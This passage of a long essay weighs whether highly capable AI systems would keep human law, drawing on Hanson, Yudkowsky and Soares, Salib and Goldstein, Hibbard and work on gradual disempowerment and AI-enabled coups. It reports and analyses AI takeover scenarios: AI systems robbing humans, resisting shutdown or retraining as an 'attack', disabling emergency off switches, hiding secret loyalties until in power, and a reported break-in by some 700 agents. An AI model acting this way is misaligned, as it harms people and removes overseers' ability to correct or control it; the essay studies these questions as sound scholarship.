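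Morally perfect people would not need punishment, but the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1995 that they would still need government, partly because they could disagree about facts and about what morality requires. Greater intelligence might settle many of the factual disagreements, but they would still need a common rule when the options are equally good, such as which side of the road to drive on.

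The argument works only where several agents decide independently. Hume's infinitely intelligent being has nobody to coordinate with, since it makes every decision itself. A large population of separate AI systems would probably need something like law, however capable each was, while a single system in control of everything might not. But the separate systems might need rules only among themselves. They would have to extend those rules to humans if human choices could still disrupt their plans.

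### Protection from a wise ruler

Both Hume and Chiao treat rules as a means to good decisions. Many defenders of the rule of law think it has another purpose, to protect people from being at someone else's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the example of a slave with a kindly master. The master never beats him or gives him an unreasonable order, but the slave is still unfree, because the master could do either whenever he liked. Perfect judgement would improve the master's decisions without making the slave any freer.

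Postema takes a similar view. He thinks that the main aim of the rule of law is to temper arbitrary power, and that it rests on an equality of status, not of condition, in which nobody is subordinate to anyone else. If AI took the place of law, he says, people would lose three things:

- Guidance by reasons. A car that won't start when its driver is drunk prevents drunk driving, but it doesn't ask the driver to judge or decide anything.
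- Participation. People could no longer argue their case, appeal, or help to change the rules. Experts might redesign the system, but the people it affected would have no say.
- Accountability. An engineer can explain why a thermostat failed, but that is different from calling someone to account for a decision.

Postema supports this with the claim that AI systems only find correlations and cannot weigh reasons. Aytekin, in *Deconstructing the Dichotomy*, shares his concern about participation but rejects his sharp division between human and computational reasoning. Postema's claim has become harder to defend as AI systems have improved. But his points about participation and accountability don't depend on this claim, because people could lack any say over a judge who reasoned flawlessly.

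People already defer to experts and might happily do so more often if the advice were better, but a patient can still refuse treatment or change doctors. A subject of Hume's theocracy has no such choice. People would also have to know that their ruler was wise and good. The fanatics Hume described were sure of their own merit, and their neighbours had no reliable way to check. Hume warned in paragraph 26 that the close surveillance needed to keep everyone's possessions equal would give officials so much power that it "must soon degenerate into tyranny". Deciding every case on its merits would require at least as much knowledge of people's lives.

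These are good reasons for the ruled to want law, however capable the ruler is. But the ruler would act on them only if it cared about its subjects' standing as equals, or if they could still force it to.

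## Would more capable AI systems keep human law?

By late 2026 the best AI systems match professionals at some kinds of work and fall well short at others. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. In forecasting, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. AI agents can also act together in large numbers. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined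 a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Suppose AI systems come to surpass people at nearly everything, and some are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers or users did not want. Human courts might then be unable to compel such systems to obey the law. Whether they would obey it anyway depends largely on what they would need from people and from one another.

### A law that AI systems need for themselves

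In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether robots and people share the same law. Most of his students wanted robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, while experts he met at a workshop wanted them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focused on the wrong thing. He argued that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could trade and where the law kept theft and violence in check, rather than look for a country of sickly people or choose one by how its residents answered a survey about values.

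Hanson wrote that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them as productive, law-abiding partners. Later, he expected, people would have few skills to sell and would live more like retirees abroad, on what they own. He thought they could still live well if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. A robot that relied on property law when dealing with other robots would then have a reason not to undermine that law by robbing a human.

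Foreign retirees often cannot vote in their new country and still keep their savings, which supports Hanson's comparison. But the country gains from their spending, its own citizens expect to grow old, and a government that robbed foreigners might have to answer to their home state. Humans among far more capable AI systems could not count on any of these protections.

In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson recalled that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep. He thought people could avoid this fate because modest savings now, protected by secure property rights later, would support many descendants. He also argued that modern ways of preventing war and theft depend far more on commitments and monitoring than on empathy, so they might work with creatures very unlike us. The example is still worrying, because the people who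 made the rules never let horses own anything, which left them without savings.

Hanson said little about why powerful robots would not agree to rob humans while continuing to respect one another. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on his proposal, supplies a mechanism by describing law as a very large group whose members commit in advance to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. A faction that wants to rob humans has to win over a majority, measured by power, before the rest find out and punish it, and anyone it approaches has a reason to report it. If it succeeded, members of the winning majority would also know that a majority robs a minority when it can, and that they might be in the next minority.

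Suppose a hundred equally strong AI systems own 100 points each, and all humans together own 100. If the systems seize the human property and share it equally, each gains 1 point. The seizure is not worthwhile if the precedent creates even a 1 per cent chance that a system will later lose everything in the same way. If humans instead own 10,000 points, half of the total, each system gains 100, and the seizure is worthwhile unless the chance of later losing everything reaches 50 per cent. On this reasoning, human property is safest when there is too little of it to be worth taking. That fits the "comfortable if not central place" Hanson hoped for, but people would have much less protection while they still own most of the world.

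The main weakness in this mechanism, as the essay points out, is that when an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, robbing them looks like a special case, and nobody on the other side has much reason to fear being next. Under American slave law, for example, white owners' rights against one another stayed secure. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations to blur the boundary, and warns against separate laws for each group. Hanson similarly wanted people and robots to live intermingled under the same institutions. The essay also acknowledges that present law may owe some of its stability to compassion, which AI systems might lack.

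### Hens, mice and minds open to inspection

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) reply that AI systems could coordinate with one another and leave humans out. They are not sure there would be a society of AI systems. One system might gain a decisive lead over its rivals, or several might merge or build a single successor to represent all their goals. Even if many separate systems had their own law, Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it would protect humans.

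They compare human property to a hen's eggs. Nobody who sees a man collect his hen's eggs concludes that he would steal from his neighbours. Likewise, AI systems could take what humans own without giving one another reason for distrust.

This shows that a group can keep strict rules of property among its own members while taking freely from outsiders, but it does not show that humans would be outsiders. No court ever recognised a hen as the owner of her eggs, whereas a human's title to a field might be recorded in the same register as an AI system's title to the next one. If the AI system had bought its field from a human, denying that humans could own land would cast doubt on its own title. A man who cheated a small child out of her inheritance would also alarm his neighbours far more than one who collected eggs, although the child is nearly as helpless as the hen.

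But Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example than the hen when they point out that, until fairly recently, people did not even respect the property of humans from other cultures. The Native nations of California understood their treaties well enough to negotiate them but still lost their land.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to have ways of trusting one another that humans lack. The systems might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest, or jointly supervise the building of a third system that they all trusted. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them.

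If AI systems acquire these abilities, the mechanism behind Hanson's proposal becomes much weaker. Conspirators who can check one another's intentions are less likely to confide in an informer. A majority that can bind itself to stop after robbing humans sets no precedent, so each of the hundred systems could take its 1 point without fear of being next. But the same abilities would make any agreement among AI systems more reliable, including one to protect humans, if the systems had a reason to make it. The prediction that they would agree to exclude humans assumes that humans would have too little power to be worth including.

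Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how unstable such an arrangement would be by imagining a city that legally belongs to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power, even though nobody could say exactly when or how.

They are surely right about the mice, but mice, unlike humans, cannot understand the law that makes them owners, notice that someone has disobeyed it, or complain. Conitzer makes a similar comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* and acknowledges another difference, which is that people create AI, whereas ants never had a chance to shape what humans want. If the mice had designed the humans in their city, the mice's rule might have lasted longer.

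Law also protects some owners who cannot defend their property, such as infant heirs, because courts punish trustees who steal from them. But in the mouse city, every judge is a human who would gain by ruling against the mice. The example shows that legal title is worth little to owners whom nobody powerful will defend. It does not show whether any AI system would have a reason to defend humans.

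### The default game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look to trade for a reason AI systems would keep human law. They sort AI systems into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or defeating humans but would take a serious risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein think law can change the outcome only for moderate-power systems, which cover a wide range on either side of human ability. They assume that such a system has goals that conflict with human ones and can anticipate what people will do.

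Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. It has no free time or money to pursue its own goals. If a company can replace a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent, it has a strong reason to do so and may legally delete the old system. If the old system resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company. The threat of punishment will not deter the system, because it already expects to lose everything.

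Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI system counts. The table gives the AI side's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

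This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Hobbes's neighbours faced, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

### Why bare protections fail

One remedy is to forbid owners to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent, while still letting them make the system work for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans would then exploit the system instead of destroying it, which would leave humans with 3,500 points and the AI with 1,500. Neither side would attack, since the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would gain more by exploiting it than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

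Oddly, humans have to keep exploiting the AI to stay safe under this peace. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

This protection is also fragile. Suppose attacking a side that does not fight back is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans have to give up at least 1,000 of this to make obedience as good for the AI as fighting, which leaves them at most 2,999. Ignoring the AI is worth 3,000 to them, so they would do that instead, and the AI would attack. With the other payoffs unchanged, the protection can work only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000.

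The AI would also have little reason to believe that the protection would last, because every point it gained would come at humans' expense, and humans could take it back by repealing the law. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, the commitment problem would give them a reason to attack while they could still win.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who injure them. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised never to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small bargain, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time.

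Without enforcement, each small bargain is itself a prisoner's dilemma. It is worth 3 points to each side if both perform, but 5 to a side that takes what the other provides and gives nothing back. If the victim can sue for damages, cheating brings only 2 points, so both sides perform. The other two rights, to own property and to sue over harm, make contracts worth having. An AI system that could not own property might lose whatever it earned, and one that could not sue over harm might have to accept any terms from a person who threatened to destroy it.

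Trade can continue for as long as neither side attacks. An attack on a peaceful partner earns 5,000 points once, while trade earns each side 3 points a round. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have earned by attacking at the start.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they come from human groups, none of which was close to being able to do without everyone else.

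The model also ignores impatience, which can mean that no number of rounds is enough, although Salib and Goldstein think it would usually just increase the number required. If a side values each round at δ times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. How demanding this is depends on how often the sides trade. If they trade daily, it comes to about 0.8 a year, which many people and companies would meet. The argument therefore requires trade to be either very frequent or large compared with the prize for attacking.

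Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mistrust can still lead to war. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, but it would get 1,000 if it attacked too. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it need only be about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains possible, but think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that humans intend to trade.

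A more serious problem is that they treat the reward for attacking as a one-time gain. Land and power stations keep producing after a war, as the prize did in the contest model. A long future then adds to the value of conquest as well as trade, so extra rounds no longer favour peace. An AI system would have to compare what it gains each day from people's work with what it could gain each day from the resources that keep them alive.

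### What a person's work is worth

Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than most people think. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by doing it. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could perhaps prepare her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long.

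Suppose an AI system can turn one hour on a computer chip into research worth 20 points. It could also use half an hour of chip time to steer a robot through repairs that would take a human mechanic a whole day. Hiring the mechanic saves the AI that half hour, worth 10 points, so it gains at any wage below 10 points even though it is the better mechanic. If it becomes ten times better at research and no better at repairs, the half hour she saves is worth 100 points. A more capable AI could therefore value human help more.

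But the mechanic needs food, heat and somewhere to live. Suppose that her work is worth 10 points a day, and that the land and energy that sustain her would yield 50 points a day if the AI seized them. By seizing them, it would lose 10 points and gain 50, so it would be 40 points a day better off. Her comparative advantage has not gone away, since hiring her is still better for the AI than ignoring her. But comparative advantage explains only why trade is better than no trade, and the AI has a third option, which is robbery. If self-interest is all that restrains the AI, she is safe only when

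w ≥ s − c,

where w is the daily value of her work, s is what her land and energy would yield, and c is the cost of seizing them, spread over the same days. With these figures, robbing her has to cost the AI at least 40 points a day. Otherwise she is in the position of Hume's creatures, however useful she is.

Salib and Goldstein accept that there is such a limit. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips. People don't need advanced chips to survive, and extra energy is useless to an AI without chips to run on it, so s might be close to zero. But making chips also takes land and energy, and an AI that could build its own factories would eventually want both. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by developing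 fusion power. Fusion would make the mechanic's energy less valuable to the AI, but not necessarily her land.

Hanson's proposal does not require human work to be worth anything. If other AI systems would punish a robbery, c is high and even a retired mechanic is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such punishment and think humans could do little to resist. In that case c is low, and a mechanic is safe only while her work is worth more than the resources she lives on.

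### Keeping a balance, and when to grant rights

An AI system with money could buy chips, weapons or political influence, so giving AI systems rights might turn a moderate-power system into a high-power one. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would not make war more likely, because in their model war is practically certain without rights. They acknowledge that rights might postpone a war until the AI was sure to win it.

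To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence, and could require them to record how they use their computing power. Since many breaches would do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how far a breach helped the system escape control. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. They make no firm recommendation about votes, but point out that foreign companies often have secure contracts without political rights.

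Humans could also make themselves more dangerous to attack. Even an imperfect worldwide off switch for AI could deter an attack by making it risky. An automatic system that crippled the production of advanced chips in an emergency might harm an AI far more than it harmed people. But an AI that knew about such a system would have a reason to disable it before attacking.

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before the first moderate-power system appears. Since nobody is likely to know exactly when that will be, they think early is better than late. Humans could keep everything a low-power system produces, so sharing the proceeds would give later systems some evidence that humans mean to go on trading. Humans should still wait until a system can use the rights to its own benefit. For a similar reason, most American states let children cancel their contracts.

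One worry about giving AI systems rights is that people could not take them back. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite against AI systems after a frightening attack, and that the rights would not stop them. This weakens their argument, because the rights are supposed to assure AI systems that humans will not turn on them, and rights that humans would drop in an emergency provide less assurance. A successful attack might also leave nobody able to withdraw the rights.

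Their claim that rights are worth the risk depends on the default game being a prisoner's dilemma. They mention that other games are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to solve. If people could keep correcting misaligned systems without provoking a war, granting rights would create a new danger.

### One system or many, and what it wants

Hanson's argument requires many AI systems with different goals, none stronger than the rest combined. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether there will be many, and that relying on it is a bad way to start a plan. Salib and Goldstein model all AI systems as a single actor, because copies with identical goals could coordinate closely enough to behave like one. Their argument does not require AI systems to compete, but it also cannot rely on competitors to punish a robbery. The agents that broke into Hugging Face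 worked together without permission, but they were one company's agents in one evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would combine against people.

The speed of change affects every part of the dispute. If AI improves slowly, people and AI systems have time to build up trade and to own property under the same rules. If it improves quickly, one system is more likely to gain a decisive lead. In Powell's account of the commitment problem, such a large, sudden shift in power makes bargaining break down. People also learn new work slowly. Salib and Goldstein note that many Americans never recovered when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and warn that AI could wipe out a human advantage in years instead of decades. The jump in the best score on the Remote Labor Index took only thirteen months.

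The two sides also disagree about how much an AI system's motives matter. Hanson thought people need not care much what robots want, as long as the robots get it by trading. One reader objected that if people can build robots to value obeying the law, they can give robots other values too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argued that it would be easier to enforce contracts that pay younger generations to keep particular loyalties than to prove that an AI system's values will always be benign. But somebody has to be strong enough to enforce those contracts after the younger generation becomes more powerful.

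Salib and Goldstein's own example shows that whether an AI system would keep the law depends heavily on its goals. Their imagined system has the goal of discovering as many prime numbers as possible. Because there is always another prime to find, it never has chip time to spare and gains by hiring people to maintain its computers. For the same reason, it can always use the energy those people consume. A system with modest goals would have less reason to hire the mechanic or to rob her. If its makers could train a system to put some value on keeping the law for its own sake, it would also have less reason to rob her. Even if it would lose nothing else by robbing her, it would leave her alone as long as it was willing to give up 40 points a day to avoid breaking the law.

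## When a few people command AI

The owner of a perfectly obedient AI system might have reason to rob people, even though the system itself would have none. Someone with enough of these systems could replace the soldiers, clerks and workers whose refusal would once have stopped him, and could then break the law without fearing the people it protected. Humans would no longer be roughly equal in power.

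### Hibbard's three assumptions

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard connected this danger to rough equality in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He described a long trend towards equality that included the end of slavery in most places and the spread of democracy and public schooling. He thought the trend arose because people are roughly equal in intelligence and have social feelings such as sympathy, guilt and shame. He noted that computers could already match the chess skill that set Garry Kasparov apart, but not the skills Kasparov shared with everyone else. AI systems have since learned to converse, so the example is out of date about computers, but it still illustrates the rough equality of human intelligence.

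In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), Hibbard listed three assumptions behind the social contract, by which he meant the laws, morals and conventions people live by:

- People have roughly the same intelligence.
- They have roughly the same motives.
- They have limited lifespans of roughly the same length.

Existing rules rely on all three. Inheritance taxes, for example, can limit a family's fortune only if its owners die. Hibbard expected far more intelligent minds to leave ordinary people out of important decisions, as adults do with children. He also expected the law to give the two groups different rights, because it already treats children separately and because the United States and other countries once forcibly sterilised people with mental disabilities. Different rights would be unjust under Rawls's threshold, because ordinary people would understand justice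 as well as they do now. Hibbard's prediction could still come true, since the threshold only sets out what people are owed.

Motives matter because a human agent usually has some compassion, whatever his employer wants. Hibbard feared that companies would build minds that valued only profit, and that governments would build minds that valued only power. He compared the owners of such minds to shareholders in a mining company that poisons a distant village. Those shareholders would be horrified to see the same conduct in their own lives.

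Wealth could produce the differences in intelligence. Hibbard's 2011 abstract, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, describes a loop in which richer people can buy bigger brains, which make them more intelligent and therefore richer still. Machines that serve different people could diverge in the same way. Suppose one investor starts with $1 million and another with $10 million. If both earn 5 per cent a year, the second still has ten times as much after fifty years. If the second can buy better AI and earns 8 per cent while the first earns 5, he ends up with about forty-one times as much.

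The loop therefore requires richer people to earn a higher rate of return, not just to own more. That would not happen if everyone could afford the best AI, or if extra intelligence soon stopped earning more than it cost. Hibbard did not estimate how likely either was. Longer lives would make the loop worse, because many fortunes are now broken up when their owners die.

Hibbard wrote that intelligent weapons would eventually let a small group rule "without the need for the cooperation of citizen soldiers". This argument doesn't depend on the loop, since a general of modest means could rule this way if the weapons obeyed him. Hibbard proposed banning such weapons by treaty, as governments had done with chemical and biological ones.

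### A condition on greater intelligence

Hibbard also proposed a bargain. Society would let a mind become much more intelligent than a normal human only if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The condition would apply to machines and to people who enhanced themselves. He added several details:

- The mind should give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, so that a majority could not gain by oppressing a minority.
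- It should count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that killing a miserable person would never seem an improvement.
- It should take more computing power only if doing so would make others happier overall.

Under this bargain, an AI system would care about the people its owner wanted to harm, so it would not simply obey its owner. The bargain replaces equality of power with a guarantee about motives. Somebody would have to check those motives and deny the extra intelligence to anyone who failed, which would be possible only while the rest of society was still strong enough to do it. Hibbard hoped that a broad democratic movement would demand such regulation, but by 2011 he was less hopeful. He thought there would be political will to stop AI from taking control of everyone, but that politics would probably favour "teaming AI with wealthy and powerful humans".

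Even a bargain that everyone kept would leave ordinary people in the position of Pettit's slave with a kindly master. The superior minds would look after ordinary people, who would have no way to make them do so.

### Three recent versions

Three works from 2025 develop the idea that rulers may stop needing people. They differ on who would end up in control and how quickly it would happen.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. Suppose it costs a state 100 points to educate a child who will later pay 150 points more in tax. A ruler who cares only about revenue pays for the schooling. If AI takes over the work and the extra tax falls to 20 points, the same schooling loses him 80 points. Drago and Laine use this reasoning to answer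 the objection that people will always want human teachers. They accept that parents will want them, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

Drago and Laine compare the result to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has less reason to make its citizens productive. They expect AI to have a stronger effect. Oil companies still need some workers, and a ruler whose oil will run out has a reason to develop other industries, but AI could replace the workers and would not run out.

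Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people and organisations that remain in control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think the powerful might lose control too. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Officials would hand decisions to AI one by one because it made each of them better or faster. This could happen without anyone planning a takeover or any AI system seeking power.

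Kulveit and colleagues name three things that citizens supply to the state: tax revenue, soldiers and police, and the human judgement used to make and apply law. The last is the most distinctive part of their argument. Judges and officials now use discretion when they apply rules, which keeps the law connected to what people find tolerable. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it could become so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to understand it.

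They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer and safer than ever and still vote, but their votes have little effect on what the state does. In the absolute case, they may be unable to afford food or land because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. A legal order could survive relative disempowerment, with courts sitting every day and most people following the rules, but it would be hard to call this the rule of law, because the public could no longer make the state obey its own rules.

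Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They identify three dangers:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally.
- Someone who helped to build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would hide until they were running the army or the government.
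- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

A coup of this kind would need only enough AI to do the work of the people who could stop it, so it could happen before AI replaced most workers, while the state still depended on taxes from ordinary wages. The new rulers would still need taxpayers, which might restrain them for a time. Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with one, but a government could also build its military systems with strict limits on who may give which orders.

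### AI as one of the many hands

Anthropic addresses the same danger in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and act. Anthropic observes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

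Claude is supposed to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check the power gained, and whether the people involved are acting openly. It must refuse to help with the most severe attempts, without exception. This rule covers only Claude's own actions, so it doesn't require Claude to stop a coup by others.

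Copies of one AI system, unlike human helpers, are likely to make the same choice. The ten officers in the earlier example each had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others did. If AI copies had the same chance but always decided alike, they would all refuse 30 per cent of the time, however many the ruler needed. If training made refusal almost certain, they would be a better check than any army has been. But anyone who removed the tendency to refuse would remove it from every copy at once.

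This gives great power to whoever trains the system. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and train Claude again, and a government that dislikes Claude's refusals can use another company's model. An article in Lawfare objects to calling the document a constitution, because a real one protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power. The objection is fair with respect to Anthropic's own power. The document tells Claude to refuse illegitimate requests from the company but gives nobody outside the company the power to enforce this.

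### How much employers still need people

If dependence on people is ending, employment should show early signs. Drago and Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring junior staff, and that layoffs will then spread upwards through each firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI language models could do or help with.

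Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to help with them. These details fit the first stage of Drago and Laine's prediction.

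The later stages have not appeared. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that it was a mistake to attribute an earlier version of these figures to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They dispute one rival explanation, higher interest rates, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, that it is smaller in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

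Canadian evidence gives the AI explanation less support. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for workers under 30 and for those without a bachelor's degree. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that Canada's youth unemployment was worst among teenagers, few of whom would be applying for the office jobs that AI is most likely to affect.

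Companies have mixed expectations about how AI will affect employment. Genre and Parpais analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. But the Banque de France (2026) also reported that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This may simply be because growing firms adopt AI sooner.

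The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has started to fall over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produces has risen. INSEE expects this to affect young people entering the labour market in both countries. But this is only one industry, and DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

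By late 2026, then, employers in some occupations may need fewer beginners, but they still need nearly everyone else. This is only indirect evidence about law. Workers' power over an employer depends on how costly it would be to replace them when they refuse, and they could lose that power before they lose their jobs. Payroll figures also don't measure how many soldiers a government needs.

### Employees who build the replacement

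The people who develop AI would be among the hardest for their companies to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to back an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The letter shows that staff of rival companies can act together on a matter of public safety. But it was a request to a government, not a strike, so it does not show that they could stop a project their employers wanted to continue.

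Two earlier disputes better illustrate what refusal can achieve. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. OpenAI's employees used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board was supposed to oversee, so we cannot assume that helpers will always restrain the powerful.

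AI companies are also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, the signatories' successors could write the same letter, but they would have no work to withhold.

### Oil states that did not turn despotic

Critics can point out that resource wealth has not had the same effect everywhere. Drago and Laine discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, using research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014 and had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

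A ruler whose income doesn't depend on citizens can therefore choose whether to be generous to them. Eibl and Hertog think rulers choose generosity when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Surveillance and armed drones might remove that fear, which makes Oman a less reassuring example. Oman's hospitals also show only that the sultan provided for his subjects, not that he was subject to the rule of law. He was an absolute monarch, and his subjects couldn't enforce any rule against him.

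Norway is a stronger counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, yet its government still answers to courts and voters. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a working legal system, before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state comes to depend less on its people.

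But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs taxpayers, and it still needs people to staff its army and courts. No one has yet seen what happens when a government needs none of these people.

### Shared AI and organised citizens

Technology can also make power more equal. An online chapter of The Intelligence Curse describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite who fought from chariots had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Whole armies of foot soldiers later had iron weapons, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

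AI could resemble iron only if both the software and the computing power to run it spread widely. Developers already release some models that anyone with suitable computers can download and run, but equal access to a model does not make people equally powerful. If one man can afford to run a million copies and each of a million citizens can run one, the citizens match him only if they act together.

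Spreading powerful AI also has risks, and *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticises Anthropic for concentrating on the dangers of centralised power and neglecting those of decentralised power. If any small group could use AI to make a biological weapon, frightened citizens might want a government strong enough to prevent it. Drago and Laine accept part of this argument. They would first strengthen society's defences against such attacks, partly to remove the excuse for centralising control, and then make AI available to as many people as possible.

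AI could also help citizens organise. In the earlier mutiny example, a trustworthy AI could ask every officer in confidence whether they would join, and announce the result only if enough said yes. A ruler's AI could read the same officers' messages and identify the likely mutineers first. Which side gained more would depend on who controlled the communications. Drago and Laine hope for better tools of this kind, but expect AI to replace workers before the tools are ready.

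Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to another, but not how people notice these losses and fight back. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause major conflict before AI has replaced many people.

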